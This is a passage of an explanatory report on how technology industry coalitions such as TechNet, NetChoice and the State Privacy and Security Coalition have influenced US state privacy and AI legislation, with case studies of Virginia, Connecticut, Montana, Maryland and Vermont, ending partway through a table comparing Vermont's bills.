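# How industry coalitions have shaped state laws on privacy, self-driving vehicles and AI in the United States

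## How a state bill becomes law and where industry groups can act

US state legislatures have written most of the binding rules on consumer data, self-driving vehicles and artificial intelligence. Congress has debated national laws on all three but has passed no comprehensive one. The companies these rules would bind usually work together on legislation through industry coalitions. Coalitions draft state bills, oppose them and ask for changes. They also sue over state laws and lobby Congress to override them. Some companies pay for campaigns in favour of regulation, and members of the same coalition often disagree. This report examines how companies' organised support or opposition affects whether a state technology law passes, what it requires, who can enforce it and how long it lasts.

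Most bills fail regardless of what anyone does. The American Innovators Network (2026), an association of AI start-ups and their investors, counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills introduced by state legislators in 2025. Of that year's bills affecting how private companies develop or use AI, 9.5% passed, according to a Future of Privacy Forum tally in Pluribus News' *State lawmakers gear up for AI regulation battles in ‘26* (2025). Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, wrote that nearly every state with a 2026 session had introduced AI legislation. At these rates, a bill that an association opposes will usually fail, and the association can claim credit whether or not its opposition made a difference.

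### From draft to statute

A bill starts with a text and a sponsor, the legislator who introduces it. Few legislators can write a privacy or AI statute from scratch, and many begin with a model bill, a ready-made text offered to lawmakers in several states. Pluribus News reported that Matt Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has pointed state lawmakers to one from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative organisation. Privacy advocates have model bills too. *Laboratories of Capture*, a study of seven states by Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland, reports that an Amazon lobbyist wrote the Virginia privacy bill that other states went on to copy. The study was done for Issue One, a political reform group that wants stronger privacy laws, and its records of hearings and filings deserve more trust than its interpretations of motive.

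A committee then hears witnesses and amends the text, and companies can supply the expert witness. When Alaska's House Judiciary Committee took up a privacy bill in March 2022, Microsoft's Ryan Harkins testified for the entire meeting, giving a 30-minute presentation and answering members' questions about private lawsuits. The bill went no further. Zeng and colleagues call the hearing the most damning moment for the bill, though the order of events alone doesn't prove that Harkins stopped it. A coalition can also find another legislator to sponsor a milder bill on the same subject, which divides supporters of the stronger bill and uses up staff time.

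Much committee lobbying concerns wording. On April 1, 2026 TechNet (2026), a trade association of technology companies, wrote to a Rhode Island Senate committee about a bill on AI companions, chatbots that simulate social interaction. TechNet did not ask the senators to kill it. It asked them to

- exclude low-risk tools, such as those for research or office work;
- require "reasonable efforts" to respond to users at risk of self-harm, where the bill had an absolute duty;
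- delete or clarify a reference to "financial harm";
- accept any clear notice that the user is talking to a machine, where the bill fixed the wording and repeated it every three hours;
- let only the attorney general enforce the law, and not injured users.

It also suggested that the fixed notice might violate the First Amendment. Several of these are sensible drafting points, but adopting them all would leave a law with the same title that covered fewer products and exposed companies to fewer lawsuits.

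A bill that clears committee needs floor votes, and in every state but Nebraska two chambers must agree on one text before the session closes. Opponents can therefore defeat a bill for that year by delaying a vote past the last day. The governor's opinion also matters at this stage because the governor can veto the bill. In 2025 Connecticut's Senate substantially amended an AI bill on the floor after Governor Ned Lamont's administration objected to state-by-state rules. NetChoice (2026), another trade association, reminded legislators of this when it testified against the next year's bill. Industry groups can lobby a governor and then cite the governor's objections to legislators.

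The governor can sign a bill, veto it or bargain over it. New York has a formal tool for bargaining called the chapter amendment, a change that the governor and legislature agree on as a condition of signing and enact afterwards. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced AI models, the start-up lobby group American Innovators Network welcomed her amendments but still criticized the law in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*.

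Many statutes then leave the details to an agency, which proposes rules and takes comments. Companies can press the agency for a narrower definition or a later deadline. They can also go back to the legislature. Colorado postponed its 2024 AI Act until June 30, 2026, and the legislature repealed and replaced it shortly before that date (LexBlog, 2026).

Industry groups can also sue, and the prospect of a lawsuit can influence a bill before a vote. NetChoice can make that threat more credibly than most trade associations. Its *About Us* lists suits against ten states, including one against Maine, which in 2010 repealed the challenged law on minors' use of online services. In its Connecticut testimony, NetChoice cited permanent injunctions it had won in Arkansas, Louisiana and Ohio, and told the committee that the AI bill would expose the state to the same outcome.

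### Short sessions and small staffs

State legislatures differ greatly in their ability to check what lobbyists tell them. Kousser (2025), in *Importance of State Legislatures Then and Now*, classifies 10 as professional, 28 as hybrid and 12 as citizen legislatures, whose members typically have other jobs. The ten full-time legislatures average 1,250 staff, compared with 160 in those where lawmaking takes about half the time of a full-time job (Ballotpedia, *States with a full time legislature*). Sessions average 8.5 months in California and just under two months in Arkansas and Florida (Pew Research Center). Four states, including Texas and Montana, hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years (Ballotpedia, *Dates of 2025 state legislative sessions*).

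Kousser observes that reformers wanted expert staff partly to make lobbyists less powerful. Where staff are few, a company that can explain the technology and supply usable bill text has a large advantage. Short sessions also hurt unpaid advocates. The Nexus of Privacy's *2026 Washington state legislature* (2026), an overview of several bills on which its writer testified, was not finished until halfway through a 60-day session.

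Legislators with few staff find it hard to refuse bill language written by outsiders, though a sponsor who knows the subject can still do so. In Montana in 2023, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican, introduced a privacy bill based on Connecticut's law. He and his colleagues had weeks to consider a subject on which national lobbyists had worked for years. The lobbyists never met Zolnikov in person but sent him "technical" changes by email and phone, often at the last minute. Andrew Kingman of the State Privacy and Security Coalition, which represents companies in several industries, praised the draft at a hearing but privately urged Zolnikov to drop the Connecticut model. Three months later, Zeng and colleagues report, Kingman was advocating the same model in Maryland. Zolnikov resisted the most aggressive changes, and the bill became law.

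### Who can sue, and whose law prevails

Congress came closest to passing a national privacy law in 2022 and 2024. Both attempts failed partly because of disputes over how the law would be enforced and what would happen to existing state laws. State bills face the same two disputes.

A private right of action lets people harmed by a violation sue the company themselves. Under attorney-general-only enforcement, the state's chief legal officer alone can bring a case. Companies object that private suits reward lawyers for finding technical breaches. Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *TPA Testifies Against Proposed AI Regulation in Washington State* (2026) argues that such suits would seldom protect consumers and would enrich trial lawyers. TechNet adds that a single public enforcer is more consistent and can give priority to serious harms. Zeng and colleagues reply that a single agency is already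 overburdened. Both sides may be right about the facts, since private suits bring more cases, including some weak ones, while a busy attorney general may bring almost none. A company's expected cost from breaking a law can therefore depend as much on who can enforce it as on the duties it imposes.

Preemption occurs when a higher government's law overrides a lower one's. Congress can preempt state laws, and a state can preempt its cities' laws. Suppose a federal law gave companies 45 days to delete a customer's data on request, and a state law gave them 30. The stricter state rule would stand under floor preemption but not under ceiling preemption. A moratorium instead bans states from making or enforcing a class of laws for a fixed period, and it need not replace those laws with a federal rule.

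Zeng and colleagues want a federal privacy floor. TechNet's *Get the Facts* argues for a national AI framework that preempts state rules, and American Innovators Network's *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation* backed a temporary halt. For vehicles, by contrast, the federal government already has sole authority to set standards for design, construction and performance, according to Farrah's (2025) statement to a House subcommittee, *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*. Farrah, who runs the self-driving industry's trade association, wanted the federal government to use that authority. In the absence of such federal action, 26 states had passed statutes on the deployment of self-driving vehicles by June 2025.

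Companies usually defend preemption by arguing that a patchwork of state laws costs so much to follow that one national rule should replace it. NetChoice told Connecticut's legislators that an AI company would have to satisfy their bill along with separate regimes in Colorado, Texas and California, each with its own definitions. Those costs are real, and they weigh most on small firms. But Kingman's advice in Montana would have made that state's law less like Connecticut's, which is hard to reconcile with wanting uniform rules regardless of how strict they are.

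### The recurring groups

A trade association is a standing organisation that lobbies for its members, usually from one industry, on whatever affects them, and it can make a bill harder to pass. A multi-industry coalition brings together companies from different industries on a shared subject. Chanes Martinez, counsel for the State Privacy and Security Coalition, told New Mexico legislators that it has more than 30 companies and six trade associations, from retail to healthcare. A campaign fund spends money on elections and can try to unseat a bill's sponsor. The largest in this field, Leading the Future, began with $100 million for state and national races and backing from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Fortune, 2025).

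The table covers seven groups that appear repeatedly in fights over state laws. The information on NetChoice's membership comes from a court declaration by its general counsel, Cleland (2026).

| Group | Members or backers include | What it does | According to |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Privacy and Security Coalition | Amazon, Comcast, Google, Meta, NetChoice, TechNet | Drafts and negotiates privacy bills; urges states to study AI before regulating it | Zeng and colleagues; Chanes Martinez |
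| TechNet | Apple, Amazon, Google | Lobbies in Congress and all 50 states; has about 100 members | Zeng and colleagues; TechNet |
| NetChoice | Amazon, Google, Meta, Netflix, Airbnb, PayPal | Testifies against bills and sues states | Cleland; NetChoice |
| Chamber of Progress | Apple, Google, Amazon, Meta | Lobbies from the centre-left; runs a project on state AI bills | Zeng and colleagues; Pluribus News |
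| Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) | Apple, Google, Amazon | Tracks and lobbies on state bills; joined NetChoice in suing Florida and Texas | Zeng and colleagues; NetChoice |
| Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association | Waymo, Zoox, Aurora, Ford, General Motors, Uber, UPS | Seeks national standards for self-driving vehicles | Farrah |
| American Innovators Network | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Scale AI, Skydio | Lobbies and advertises for AI start-ups, which it calls "Little Tech" | American Innovators Network; Pluribus News |

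The seven groups overlap considerably in their members and backers, so legislators who hear from four of them may be hearing largely from the same companies. Google belongs to or backs five of the seven, and Waymo, which has the same parent company, belongs to a sixth. At a Utah hearing in 2022, TechNet's representative spoke for no more than 30 seconds, to agree with "his colleague Anton" from the State Privacy and Security Coalition.

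Membership in a coalition is a poor guide to what a particular company wants. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both belong to TechNet. Chamber of Progress says its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions (National Law Review, *Chamber of Progress*), although a partner that disagrees can presumably stop paying. At the launch of the American Innovators Network, Luther Lowe of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, said that "six or so huge companies" should not dictate policy. But the network opposed the RAISE Act, a bill aimed at the largest developers, in a memo described in City & State New York's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025).

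Industry's opponents vary by subject. Unions, chiefly the Teamsters, fight driverless trucks because their members drive trucks. Consumer and privacy groups take part in all the data disputes and many of the AI ones. The hearing record of the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025) includes statements by Consumer Reports and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) against a ban on state AI laws. AI safety groups, which worry about catastrophic misuse or loss of control of advanced models, became active later, notably in support of California's SB 1047. Trial lawyers want private rights of action and have a financial interest in them, since they represent injured people for a share of the award.

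Industry and privacy groups can take opposite views of the same bill language. Chanes Martinez praised state laws that limit data collection to what is reasonably necessary for the purposes a company has disclosed, saying this rules out mass collection. In its *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, the privacy group EPIC objected to similar language in that federal bill because a company can simply disclose more purposes.

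### What counts as evidence of influence

Lobbying spending is the weakest evidence of influence. Microsoft raised its spending in Washington state from about $389,000 in 2018 to over $1 million in 2019, while promoting a privacy bill that died. Microsoft and Amazon are both based there and have plenty of other business with the legislature, so the increase may not have been only about privacy. Percentages can mislead even more when the starting amount is small. Zeng and colleagues report a 19,000% rise in Microsoft's Montana spending, to $40,000, which implies that it started at roughly $200. Disclosure rules also vary by state. Maine makes lobbying clients name the bills they worked on, while Utah's disclosures contain no spending figures. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated on bills like the RAISE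 Act, but even when the target is known, spending shows only that a company cared about the bill.

Testimony is more useful because it records a specific request that anyone can compare with the final text. If Rhode Island had adopted all of TechNet's amendments, that would suggest TechNet had influenced the law. But other witnesses may have asked for the same changes, and Kingman's conduct in Montana shows that public requests may differ from private ones.

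Matching text is stronger evidence of industry influence, particularly when a lobbyist's dated draft contains the same unusual phrase as the later bill. It can still mislead, because legislatures copy one another. Chanes Martinez counted eighteen state privacy laws built on a common framework. A legislator who borrowed from a neighbouring state would produce the same match as one who took the text from Amazon.

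A sponsor's admission is the best of the four, because the sponsor knows where the bill's wording came from. Utah's Senator Kirk Cullimore said at a hearing that his privacy bill had "a lot of input" from business interests. Senator James Maroney of Connecticut acknowledged that the final language of his 2022 privacy law was a compromise he had worked out in conversation with Kingman.

None of these alone shows that a law would otherwise have been different. Before Maroney's bill passed, another Connecticut senator, Bob Duff, proposed a privacy bill with a private right of action in 2020 and a revised version in 2021, and both failed. Without Kingman, the state might have had a stronger law in 2022, or no law for a third year. Consumer Reports backed the compromise because it feared that something weaker would pass instead.

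## State privacy laws: from California's ballot measure to the Virginia model

California voters can pass a statute through a ballot initiative. The legislature cannot then change it without voter approval, unless the initiative allows it. In 2018 this rule helped give the state the country's first comprehensive privacy law, which covers consumer data across the economy, not just in one industry.

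Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, paid for a ballot initiative that would have given Californians rights over the data that companies hold about them. Legislators feared that voters would approve it, according to Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). They preferred a statute because mistakes in an initiative would be hard to correct after it passed, and companies preferred one because they could not negotiate with voters. In June 2018 the legislature rushed through a substantially similar bill, the California Consumer Privacy Act, and Mactaggart withdrew the initiative.

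Under the deal, Californians could find out what a business had collected about them, have it deleted and stop the business from selling it. They could sue only over data breaches, and the attorney general enforced everything else. The Act did not give sensitive data, such as health records, special protection or let people correct errors. Privacy laws in other countries typically do both, as Francis (2025) notes in *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law*.

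Accounts differ on how much companies gained from the switch to a statute. Dickinson, a law professor who opposes most technology-specific legislation, writes that legislators relied partly on lobbyists' language and that the Act's vague definitions and exceptions favoured industry. He adds that large companies could absorb its costs more easily than small ones, which California's attorney general also expected in an impact assessment. Color of Change's *The Tech Industry Playbook To Pass Weak, Ineffectual State 'Privacy' Laws*, a 2025 campaign paper, credits the Act to the ballot question rather than to lobbying. The two accounts are compatible, because the initiative forced legislators to pass a law and lobbyists then influenced its content.

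In 2020 voters approved Proposition 24, another Mactaggart initiative. It added rights to correct data and to limit how businesses use sensitive data. It also created the California Privacy Protection Agency, which writes detailed rules and enforces them.

Proposition 24 makes the law hard to weaken. The legislature can amend it by a simple majority, but only in ways that further the measure's purpose of protecting privacy. Legislators have since added protections, including a 2025 requirement that web browsers offer a setting that sends an opt-out request to every site the user visits. Companies that wanted to remove protections would probably need another ballot measure or federal preemption. Other states passed their privacy laws as ordinary statutes, which later legislatures can weaken without meeting such a condition.

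### Washington's failed bill and Virginia's law

No other state has used California's law as its main model. Francis suggests that the law changed too often to copy, and mentions coordinated lobbying for an alternative as another possible reason. His employer, the Future of Privacy Forum, takes money from technology companies and played a part in what followed, but anyone can check his comparisons against the statutes.

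The alternative came from Washington State, where legislators introduced the Washington Privacy Act in January 2019. It borrowed its structure from the European Union's data protection law. Most of the duties fall on the "controller", the company that decides why and how to use personal data, and fewer fall on a "processor" that handles data for the controller.

Microsoft led the campaign for the bill. Its president, Brad Smith, phoned legislators himself, and its lobbyist Ryan Harkins marked up the final draft, crossing out sections he disliked, Zeng and colleagues report. Amazon's lobbying spending in the state rose 547% in a year, to $2.3 million. The attorney general's office asked for a private right of action, but legislators left it out. The bill passed the state Senate but died in April. Its supporters failed again in several later years, largely because legislators could not agree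 on whether consumers should be able to sue.

Virginia passed a law on the same framework in 2021. The bill's sponsor, Senator David Marsden, has said that an Amazon lobbyist drafted it. Zeng and colleagues identify the lobbyist as Meade Spotts, who worked for Amazon on contract. Washington's legislators had already been debating the framework for two years, so it did not originate with Amazon. According to Color of Change, which cites a Reuters investigation, Amazon had picked out Marsden years earlier under a programme for cultivating friendly lawmakers that it called "watering the flowers". The bill passed both chambers within six weeks of its introduction, and the law took effect in January 2023.

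Zeng and colleagues give these figures for the lobbying in Virginia:

- Amazon spent $319,954 on lobbying there between May 2019 and April 2021, including $144,000 on Spotts's firm.
- Amazon's political donations in the state rose from $27,750 in 2016 to $277,500 in 2020.
- Amazon, Google and Microsoft together registered 17 lobbyists for the 2021 session, up from 12.

The payments to Spotts's firm are the most telling of these figures, because they connect money to the person who wrote the text.

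At the Senate committee hearing, Marsden introduced Stacey Gray of the Future of Privacy Forum as an expert "not advocating for any position or any industry". Senators who wanted an independent opinion of Amazon's draft questioned her. Marsden mentioned that her organisation had some corporate funding, but not that Amazon had referred him to it and had told him that Amazon was one of its funders.

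### How the two laws differ

Both laws are mostly opt-out, so a company may collect and use ordinary personal data until the person objects. The table, based on Francis, compares the laws as they stood in December 2025.

| Provision | California | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Attorney general and a privacy agency | Attorney general only |
| Consumers' right to sue | For data breaches only | None |
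| Chance to fix a violation before a lawsuit | At the enforcer's discretion, if at all | Guaranteed, with no expiry date |
| What counts as a sale of data | An exchange for money or another benefit | An exchange for money |
| Sensitive data | The company may use it until the consumer objects | The company needs consent first |
| People covered | Consumers, employees and business contacts | Consumers only |
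| Financial firms | Exempts data that federal financial privacy law covers | Exempts the whole firm |
| Limit on collection | Mainly what consumers would reasonably expect | What the company has disclosed |
| Detailed rules | Written by the agency | None |

If a law exempts financial firms as a whole, a business may claim the exemption for activities that have little to do with finance. Francis reports concern that car dealerships with a financing arm were doing so. Laws on the Virginia model also typically let companies refuse access and deletion requests for data stored under a code instead of a name, if they keep the key linking codes to names separately. California's law has no such exception.

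The limit on collection is the weakest part of the Virginia model, because a company can loosen it by disclosing more purposes for collecting data. California's rules treat disclosure as only one factor in deciding what a consumer would expect.

Virginia's law is stricter than California's in some respects, however. It requires consent before a company uses sensitive data. Laws that follow the Virginia model also extend the right of deletion to data that a company obtained from someone else, while California's right of deletion covers only data collected directly from the consumer.

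Suppose the company behind a weather app records a Virginia woman's precise location and sells it to a data broker, a business that trades in personal data. Virginia law treats a location accurate to within 1,750 feet as sensitive, so the company needed her consent before collecting it. The law requires consent to be specific and informed, but she may well have agreed on a screen she barely read. She can still tell the company to stop selling her location and to delete what it has. But if the company traded the data for free software instead of money, the exchange is not a sale under Virginia's definition, and her right to stop sales does not apply.

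If the app never obtained her consent, she can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue. Before suing, the attorney general must notify the company and give it time to correct the violation. If the company does so, the state cannot sue, even if the broker has already resold her data.

If she lives in California, the app does not need her consent to sell her location data, but it must tell her when it collects the data that it intends to sell it. Exchanging the data for free software counts as a sale, and she can order the app to stop. If the company uses her location to infer things about her, she can also limit its use to providing the service. A separate 2023 California law lets her send a single deletion request to every registered data broker. The privacy agency could argue that users of a weather app do not expect it to sell their movements, even if its notice mentions sales.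 Neither the agency nor the attorney general has to let the company correct the violation before taking action, but she cannot sue over the sale herself.

Virginia therefore protects her better before the app collects anything, and California gives her more help afterwards. In both states she depends on a public official choosing to enforce the law. Some officials do, even where the law guarantees companies a chance to fix violations. Texas has such a law, and in January 2025 its attorney general sued the insurer Allstate and the data company Arity over location and driving data. Neither California nor Virginia had banned the sale of location data by the end of 2025. Oregon did so that year, while California's governor vetoed a ban on selling sensitive data in 2026.

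### Connecticut, Utah and Montana

Industry groups began recommending Virginia's law to other states almost at once. In 2021, several wrote to Alaska legislators urging them to adopt it. Colorado passed a law based on the same framework that year, and Connecticut and Utah followed in 2022.

Connecticut's final text was a compromise between Senator James Maroney and Andrew Kingman of the State Privacy and Security Coalition, reached after two years of opposition to Senator Bob Duff's stronger bills. Duff said that every lobbyist he had ever known in Hartford was in the hearing room in 2020. Associations of hospitals, health insurers, carmakers and retailers joined technology companies in fighting the 2021 version, and lobbyists told Duff that it could interfere with data collection in a public health emergency.

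Amazon spent about $191,000 on lobbying in Connecticut in 2021–22, Meta $158,000 and Google $133,000. Zeng and colleagues found that Kingman's coalition reported $4,055.50. A group does not need to spend much if a bill's sponsor is willing to work through the text with the group's lawyer.

Zeng and colleagues write that Connecticut's law closely mirrored Virginia's. R.J. Cross of the consumer group PIRG likewise called the two "not fundamentally that different" in a January 2024 article in The Record, *In patchwork of state privacy legislation, tech lobby sees a single battlefield*. Both states leave enforcement to the attorney general, but Connecticut took California's broader definition of a sale, required companies to honour automatic opt-out signals and gave teenagers more protection. In the weather app example, exchanging data for free software would count as a sale in Connecticut.

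Utah's law was weaker than Virginia's. It gave people no right to correct their data, did not require consent for the use of sensitive data and set no limit on data collection. Anton van Seventer, also of the State Privacy and Security Coalition, helped develop the text and spoke to the committee as counsel on the bill. He said that California's law had cost that state billions of dollars and driven businesses away, and that he hoped other states and eventually Congress would adopt Utah's version. The bill passed within about a month. Van Seventer's hope has mostly not come true. By the end of 2025, only Iowa and Rhode Island had also left out the limit on collection, and Utah had added the right to correct data.

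Legislators and privacy advocates told The Record that lobbyists promoted the Connecticut and Delaware laws in Democratic states and the Utah and Virginia laws in Republican ones. Montana, a Republican state, is the best-documented case. State Senator Daniel Zolnikov told The Record that companies first agreed to his use of Connecticut's text, then tried to weaken it to be more like Utah's. They told him that automatic opt-out signals were unproven and hard to comply with. They also asked for a permanent right to change their practices, which apparently meant a permanent opportunity to fix violations.

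Someone also sent Zolnikov the Maryland testimony supporting the Connecticut text, and he concluded that there was a "state-by-state effort to get the lowest common denominator concept through". This is one angry sponsor's account, and a lobbyist could fairly reply that companies ask each legislature for the best terms it is likely to give.

New Jersey's Senator Raj Mukherji had a similar experience with the bill that became law there in January 2024. Lobbyists pressed him to use Connecticut's law as a template. Dozens sent him the same objections at the last minute, often in identical words, and some callers told him they opposed the bill but did not know why. Part of the dispute was over a phrase in most state privacy laws, which provide that a violation gives no private right of action under that law "or under any other law". New Jersey's legislators dropped the quoted phrase, and industry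 groups worried that consumers might use a violation to sue under a different statute. Governor Phil Murphy tried to reassure them by maintaining in his signing statement that the bill created no right to sue under any law.

### Twenty-three states by late 2026

States passed two comprehensive privacy laws in 2021, two in 2022, seven in 2023 and seven in 2024. Including California's, there were nineteen by the middle of 2024. Francis leaves out Florida, whose law applies mostly to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, so some counts are one higher. Eighteen of the nineteen laws follow the Washington framework and cover about 108 million people, compared with 39 million under California's law.

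Color of Change cites an investigation by the news site The Markup that found 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms representing five large technology companies, TechNet or the State Privacy and Security Coalition in 31 states considering privacy bills. Many of them presumably worked on other subjects too.

Color of Change describes the laws of seventeen states, every state on Francis's list except California and Maryland, as "industry-drafted". That label is too broad, since it includes New Jersey, where Mukherji says he wrote his own bill, and Montana, which the same paper praises because Zolnikov resisted industry pressure. There is strong evidence that lobbyists supplied or negotiated the text in Virginia, Utah and Connecticut. Many other legislatures copied a framework that companies liked, which is a weaker form of influence.

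No state passed a comprehensive privacy law in 2025. Zeng and colleagues, writing before the 2026 sessions had finished, took the lack of new industry-written laws as a clear sign that legislators were pushing back, although no other kind of comprehensive bill had passed either. Francis was more cautious and suggested that the states most likely to act might already have done so. He also listed six states that had come close, among them Alabama, Oklahoma and Vermont. All three passed laws in 2026, as did Louisiana, bringing the total to twenty-three, according to CCIA (2026). The 2025 pause therefore looks more like a delay than a change in legislators' views.

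Louisiana's and Oklahoma's laws take effect on January 1, 2027, and Alabama's on May 1 of that year, according to the law firm Wiley's *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*. Louisiana's law borrows from California as well as Virginia. It covers any company that does business in the state and has annual revenue above $25 million, no matter how few residents' data the company holds, and it counts exchanging data for something other than money as a sale.

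### The argument over the Virginia model

Companies object most strongly to private lawsuits. Cross told The Record that the State Privacy and Security Coalition formed in 2008, shortly after Illinois passed a law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, that lets individuals sue. She said the coalition had since removed private rights of action in nearly every state where it had lobbied. Companies' opposition has kept states from adopting a comprehensive privacy law with a general right to sue, so nobody knows whether one would cause as much litigation as companies fear.

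Industry groups also object to the patchwork of state laws, as CCIA did in November 2026 when it called for a national framework. Some differences between the laws seem pointless. Most states treat a location as precise if it is accurate to within 1,750 feet, California and Colorado use 1,850 feet, and Minnesota bases its definition on the number of decimal places in the latitude and longitude. The extra 100 feet adds little protection, but a company's lawyers have to read all three definitions.

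The state laws are still more alike than different, as the legal scholar Daniel Solove observed in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026). In Montana, lobbyists sought changes to the rules on opt-out signals and the right to fix violations, which are not trivial differences. A common rule on these points could as easily be strict as lenient.

Companies' best argument is that a modest law is better than none. Virginians have had rights over their data since 2023. Washington's legislators would not compromise on private lawsuits, and seven years after the first bill the state still has no comprehensive law, although it has passed a separate one on health data. Some legislators who did not work from a lobbyist's draft also found the companies' argument persuasive. Marjorie Smith, who helped write New Hampshire's bill, said technology companies had urged her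 state to act because Congress had not, and to pass a law similar to those in other states. She found that reason compelling and believed the lobbyists had failed to weaken the bill.

Solove disagrees that these laws are much better than nothing. In *State Consumer Privacy Laws Are Being Corrupted by Lobbying*, written after the 2026 sessions, he gives most of them a D or an F and calls the new ones in Alabama, Oklahoma and Louisiana "tremendously weak". He objects that they rely on individuals to find each company and make a request, which hardly anybody does. He considers the limits on data collection meaningless everywhere but Maryland and the required risk assessments mostly paperwork. Above all, he expects enforcement to be weak and infrequent because people harmed by a violation cannot sue.

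The wording of the laws supports Solove on collection, but his prediction about enforcement is harder to judge because many of the laws are only a few years old and attorneys general have started to pool their efforts. A bipartisan group of state regulators formed in 2025 to enforce privacy laws together and had twelve members by 2026, according to Law360's *State Privacy Enforcer Consortium Adds Vermont To Ranks*. Solove also describes states as largely cutting and pasting from one another, which fits the first versions of many laws better than what states did next.

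### Laws that became stronger

Advocates told The Record in 2024 that weak laws would be difficult to overturn later. None of the original nineteen states has repealed its law, but many have amended theirs, and the most important amendments strengthened them. Connecticut has gone furthest:

- In 2023 it added protections for health data and for minors.
- In 2025 it extended the law to any company that handles sensitive data, apart from data used only to process a payment, and to any company that offers personal data for sale.
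- The 2025 amendment also banned targeted advertising to people under 18 and the sale of their data.

Connecticut amended the law again in 2026, so the compromise that Maroney reached with Kingman is no longer the current law.

Montana amended its law to cover companies that hold data on at least 25,000 residents, down from 50,000. It also removed companies' guaranteed chance to fix violations and added a duty of care towards minors. Colorado added rules on biometric data that also cover employers. Oregon's ban on selling precise location data also came by amendment. From January 2027, Delaware's law will apply to companies that hold data on at least 10,000 residents, down from 35,000, and will require them to check the third parties they pass data to, according to *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*.

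The states that began with the weakest laws have changed them less. Utah added a right to correct data, which its neighbours already had. Virginia added protections for children in 2024 and time limits on minors' use of social media in 2025, but at the end of that year it still had its narrow definition of a data sale and a permanent chance for companies to fix violations.

Enforcing a law can lead to amendments that its sponsor could not have won at the start. After six months of enforcement, Connecticut's attorney general recommended that the legislature narrow the exemptions for whole organisations. In 2025 legislators narrowed the exemption for financial firms to data already subject to federal law. Companies have had more success defending the ban on private lawsuits, and none of these amendments gave consumers a general right to sue.

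## Stronger privacy bills in Vermont, Maine and Maryland

In 2024 legislators in Maryland, Maine and Vermont tried to replace the weakest part of the Virginia model, its limit on collecting data. Such limits are based on data minimisation, the principle that a company should collect no more personal data than it needs. Virginia lets a company collect the data it needs for any purpose it has disclosed, while the three states' bills limited collection to what the company needed to provide the product or service the customer had asked for.

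Suppose the company behind a weather app wants to collect users' browsing history to target advertisements. Under the Virginia model, it can list advertising in its privacy notice and collect the history until a user objects. The stricter clause would prohibit this because the app does not need browsing history to provide a forecast. If the app is free, the company might argue that it cannot provide forecasts without the advertising revenue, and a court would have to decide whether that makes the data necessary.

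Maryland's bill became law, Vermont's governor vetoed his state's, and Maine's Senate voted its own down.

### Maryland's law

Maryland legislators passed the Maryland Online Data Privacy Act in April 2024 despite opposition from technology trade groups, and Governor Wes Moore signed it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Peak Privacy* (2024) explains that companies may collect only data that is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide the specific product or service a person requested. They may use sensitive data only when strictly necessary, and the law bans its sale.

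Maryland legislators gave up a private right to sue and kept the general structure that other states had taken from Washington's bill, which companies already knew. Andrew Kingman of the State Privacy and Security Coalition had urged Maryland to adopt Connecticut's text in 2023. A year later, the companies he represented got much of that structure, along with public enforcement, but lost on data collection and sales of sensitive data. This compromise may have helped the bill pass, though Zeng and colleagues did not include Maryland in their case studies and have no lobbying figures for it.

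### Vermont's vetoed bill

Vermont's legislature passed H.121 on May 10, 2024. Representative Michael Marcotte, a Republican, was the lead sponsor, and Representative Monique Priestley, a Democrat, became the bill's main champion. The House voted 139 to 3 in favor, according to The Record.

Vermont's bill combined Connecticut's framework with Maryland's limit on data collection and added a private right of action. People could have sued only data brokers and companies that handled data on more than 100,000 Vermonters, in a state of about 643,000. The violation would have had to involve sensitive data or the confidentiality of health data. The right to sue would have begun in January 2027 and expired after two years unless the legislature renewed it. These limits were a compromise between House members, who had wanted a broad right to sue, and senators, who had deleted it from an earlier draft.

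Governor Phil Scott, a Republican, vetoed the bill on June 13. In his veto letter, Scott (2024) gave three reasons:

- The right to sue would make Vermont a "national outlier". He accepted that it was narrow, but wrote that it would hurt mid-sized employers and was frightening small ones.
- The bill included design rules for online services used by children, and courts had already stopped a similar California law.
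- Its complexity and unusual definitions would be expensive for small and mid-sized businesses.

He asked the legislature to adopt Connecticut's law instead, as New Hampshire had largely done.

In her *Statement From Attorney General Clark on Governor's Veto of H.121* (2024), Attorney General Charity Clark replied that legislators had spent years consulting businesses and consumers while Scott's administration was "almost entirely absent". She also said the bill did "not apply to mom-and-pop shops" because it covered only businesses with data on at least 25,000 consumers, as Legal Newsline's *Attorney General responds to veto of Vermont Data Privacy Act* reported. But that threshold would have fallen to 6,250 consumers in July 2027, and the rules on health data and minors had no threshold. Small businesses therefore had some reason to worry about new duties but, unless they traded in data,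 almost none to worry about lawsuits.

Overriding the veto required two-thirds of each chamber. On June 17 the House voted 128 to 17 to override, but the Senate vote failed 14 to 15, according to Tech Policy Press' *Vermont Data Privacy Act*. The Future of Privacy Forum had reported that both chambers passed the bill with enough votes to override a veto, so several senators apparently changed their position after Scott vetoed it.

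### Vermont's 2026 law

The Senate passed a new bill, S.71, in March 2025. The House did not pass it until May 2026, after its commerce committee heard from privacy groups, the state's bankers and Connecticut state senator James Maroney, according to the Vermont General Assembly's *S.71 (Act 145)*. Priestley voted against the bill. Scott signed it on June 16, and it takes effect in January 2028.

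The table compares the Future of Privacy Forum's description of the bill he vetoed with the text he signed, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to consumer data privacy and online surveillance* (2026).

| Provision | H.121 (2024, vetoed) | S.71 (2026, signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Right to sue | Against data brokers and the largest data holders, for two years | None |
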